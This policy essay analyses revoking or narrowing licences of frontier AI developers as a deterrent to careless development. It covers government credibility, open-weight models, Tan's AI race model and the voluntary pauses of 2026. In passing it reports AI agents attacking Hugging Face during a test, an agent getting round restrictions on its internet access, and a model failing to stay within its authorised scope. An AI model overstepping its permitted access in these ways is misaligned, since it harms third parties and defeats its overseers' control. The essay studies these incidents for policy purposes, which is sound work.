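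Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents that leading developers have recently disclosed caused widespread deaths or more than $1bn of damage. Like the harmless bursts of a chemical tank, these incidents happen often enough for penalties to encourage care before a catastrophe, but revoking the whole licence for each one would encourage developers to hide them.

### Whether a government would close a leading developer

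When Fable disappeared in June, its users could turn to other models, including Anthropic's. If a government closed a whole company, rivals could rent its data centres and serve many of its customers. A developer may therefore be easier to replace than a power station. But there are only a few leading developers, and each closure would give the others more power over customers and more protection from the next revocation.

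Customers can affect how credible the threat of revocation is. Solicitors Journal (2026) advised lawyers to help clients avoid building a critical process around a single model, and warned that suppliers' standard terms usually leave the customer to bear the loss if a government order interrupts service. If businesses follow this advice, closing one developer will disrupt fewer of them, and officials will find it easier to act. Developers have the opposite interest, because a developer is safer from revocation when hospitals or banks depend heavily on its model.

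Rivalry with China makes permanent revocation less likely in America. An official who considered closing OpenAI or Anthropic would have to weigh the risk of helping Chinese developers catch up. In late September President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", the Associated Press reported. Yet three months earlier his administration had forced two leading models off the market. A firm might therefore reasonably expect another short suspension, but not permanent closure.

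Europe would lose less of its own industry by withdrawing an American model, but it would risk retaliation. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that after Brussels announced an €890m fine for Google, Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigns for strict enforcement, predicted that the first three to six months of the Commission's new powers would shape enforcement for years. Four months after those powers took effect, the Commission was still requesting information.

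### What withdrawal cannot reach

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so withdrawing permission to sell a model would not have prevented the attack. A company that could no longer sell its best model could also still use it to do research and build the next one. To stop such accidents, a licence would have to cover training and testing. Regulators would then have to watch activity that companies can hide more easily than a public release.

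Developers may also fail to report an accident because they do not know about it. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later that its agents had probably carried it out. Kaplow and Shavell's condition for honest reporting assumes that the person who caused the harm knows he did. A company cannot report an accident it has not noticed, even if reporting would earn it leniency, and a harsh penalty for known accidents could discourage it from looking. A duty to monitor agents and keep their logs would help with both problems. It would also leave written evidence, which in Cruise's case was easier to judge than a disputed video call.

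A developer could respond to strict rules by moving abroad. If it could earn most of its profits in other countries, it would lose much less than its total value when its home regulator revoked its licence. Data centres are hard to move, but a developer can rent computing power abroad. The June directive could reach users everywhere because it applied to the developer. The Commission can take away only European sales, and a developer might accept that loss if its other markets were growing quickly.

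Developers of "open-weight" models publish the weights, which are the numbers produced by training. Anyone with suitable hardware can use them to run the model. Once other people have copies, a regulator can stop the developer from distributing the model but can't retrieve those copies. Withdrawal may still punish the developer, but it no longer removes the danger. Guerreiro and colleagues show that a trial followed by possible withdrawal is pointless when release is irreversible.

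Solicitors Journal notes that open models have kept catching up with closed ones, usually several months later. If this continues, withdrawing a closed model after an accident may protect the public only briefly. A strict licence for closed models alone would also give developers a reason to publish their models' weights. For open models, a regulator can prevent harm only by deciding before release whether to allow it.

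### Why a smaller disaster might not slow the race

Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, argues that even a frightening accident would not stop a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can perform all human cognitive tasks. In the model, two countries decide when to deploy AGI. The winner takes most or all of the prize, but both countries suffer the same disaster if the AI is misaligned, meaning its goals conflict with human interests.

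Let W be the value of AGI, S the loser's share of it, I the cost of deploying, p the chance that the AI is safe, and D the harm to each country if it is not. The country that deploys expects

(1 − S)pW − (1 − p)D − I,

and the country that waits while its rival deploys expects

SpW − (1 − p)D.

Each prefers to deploy first if its own expected payoff from doing so is larger. The disaster term is the same in both expressions, so it cancels, and the condition is

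W > I / [(1 − 2S)p].

Deploying has a positive expected value only if

W > [I + (1 − p)D] / [(1 − S)p].

In an illustrative example, deployment costs $100bn, the AI has an 80% chance of being safe, a disaster would cost each country $5 trillion, and the loser gets nothing. Each country would race if the prize exceeded $125bn, but deploying has a positive expected value only if the prize exceeds $1.375 trillion. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region", where both countries race even though they can expect deployment to do them more harm than good.

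A smaller disaster, or "warning shot", might convince both countries that a catastrophe would be twice as costly as they had thought. In Tan's model, this change in belief does not move the $125bn threshold, and it can speed up the race if each country thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. In the example, a country that believed its AI was two percentage points more likely to be safe would deploy first, however small the prize.

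The argument depends on the warning shot changing only beliefs about D. A real accident would probably also make both countries less confident that their AI was safe, and that confidence, p, does not cancel out of the calculation. If p fell from 80% to 50%, the threshold for racing would rise from $125bn to $200bn. This modest effect contradicts the claim that a warning shot leaves the calculation unchanged.

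Tan also assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic currently have similar reported revenues. But in the example, the suicide region disappears only if the prize is split almost equally, with the loser getting about 48%. Today's market also doesn't show how the gains from AGI would be shared if the first company to build it could use it to pull further ahead.

The most doubtful assumption, when applied to companies, is that holding back cannot prevent a disaster because the rival will deploy immediately anyway. In Tan's model, safety improves with time, so both sides would gain if both waited. No government can make both the United States and China wait, but either country's government can make the companies within its borders wait. A domestic licence could therefore slow a race between OpenAI and Anthropic even if the race between countries continued.

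Losing a licence would also cost only the responsible company, so that cost would not cancel out. If the first company to deploy stood to lose a licence worth $1 trillion after a disaster, the threshold in the example would rise to $375bn. Tan agrees that a warning shot can help if it leads governments to impose such private costs. The threat would still fall far short of the $1.375 trillion needed to prevent premature deployment, and it would work only for disasters that left the company with something to lose.

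### Pauses without a licence

Developers slowed down in 2026, although none had a licence at risk. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused deployment-focused training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In late September, after an agent got round restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI announced a wider pause of work that let its most capable models use tools. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests.

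These pauses would have made no sense if every delay handed the whole prize to a rival. Some were short, though. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, only six days after resuming its largest training run. The pauses show that developers could accept a delay of some weeks after an accident, but they don't show that developers would give up their lead.

The companies had other reasons to stop. Their agents had broken into other organisations' systems, which could bring lawsuits and frighten customers. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. A developer that cannot keep its agents inside a test has reason to fix that before training stronger ones. Managers may also have been worried about harming people.

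Fear of the government may also have contributed. By the time of the August pauses, members of Congress had introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, and developers had seen two of Anthropic's models disappear in June. Cato also cites reports that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI. The pauses therefore show that developers sometimes respond to accidents before a regulator orders them to, but not what they would do without the threat of losing a model. A study that credited every pause after a licensing law to the fear of revocation would exaggerate the effect of that fear.

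### Narrower things to take away

A government can withdraw one model more easily than it can close a company, as June showed, but the penalty is smaller. Suppose a developer's permission to operate is worth $1 trillion, its newest model brings in 40% of its profits, and it will replace that model in six months. Losing the model would cost it roughly $19bn, or about 2% of that value. That is too little to deter carelessness about rare catastrophes. But if the regulator also withdrew models after smaller incidents, and carelessness raised the yearly chance of such an incident by 20 percentage points, being careless would add nearly $4bn a year to the developer's expected losses.

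A government could also withdraw permission for one use, such as hacking, and leave the rest of the model available. This harms fewer customers, but it depends on restrictions that users may get round. Anthropic expects people to eventually find jailbreaks that broadly defeat the safeguards of any model.

Limiting the computing power that a developer may use for training would threaten its future growth without affecting its current customers, as the limit on TD Bank's assets did. Like downsizing, it would take away only part of the business, here the part where new dangers are likely to arise. The penalty could be severe if developers are racing, because rivals might overtake one that went a few months without a new model. Regulators can count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use more easily than they can observe care, but they would also need to detect training on rented computers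 abroad. The open letter that Uuk summarises urges the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about their computing. More efficient training methods would weaken a fixed limit over time.

When a licence expires, the company loses its permission unless somebody decides to renew it, as with Crown Melbourne. Jayapal's ten-year term is long for this industry. If the example firm could lose its licence only at renewal, then just after a renewal the loss would be ten years away and would count for 39% as much as an immediate one. The licence would have to be worth about $13bn instead of $5bn to make the firm take care at that point. With a one-year term, $5.5bn would be enough.

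A drawback of short terms is that a company that expects to lose its licence for political reasons has less reason to be careful. Jayapal's framework would have members of Congress vote on licences for the largest companies, with conditions ranging from union representation to which businesses they may own, so carelessness would be only one of many reasons to refuse. The strength of the threat also depends on what the licence covers. A developer would lose little if an annual licence for a single model were not renewed, because it would often have replaced the model by then. The threat would be much stronger if the licence covered the company's right to train and sell its next model.
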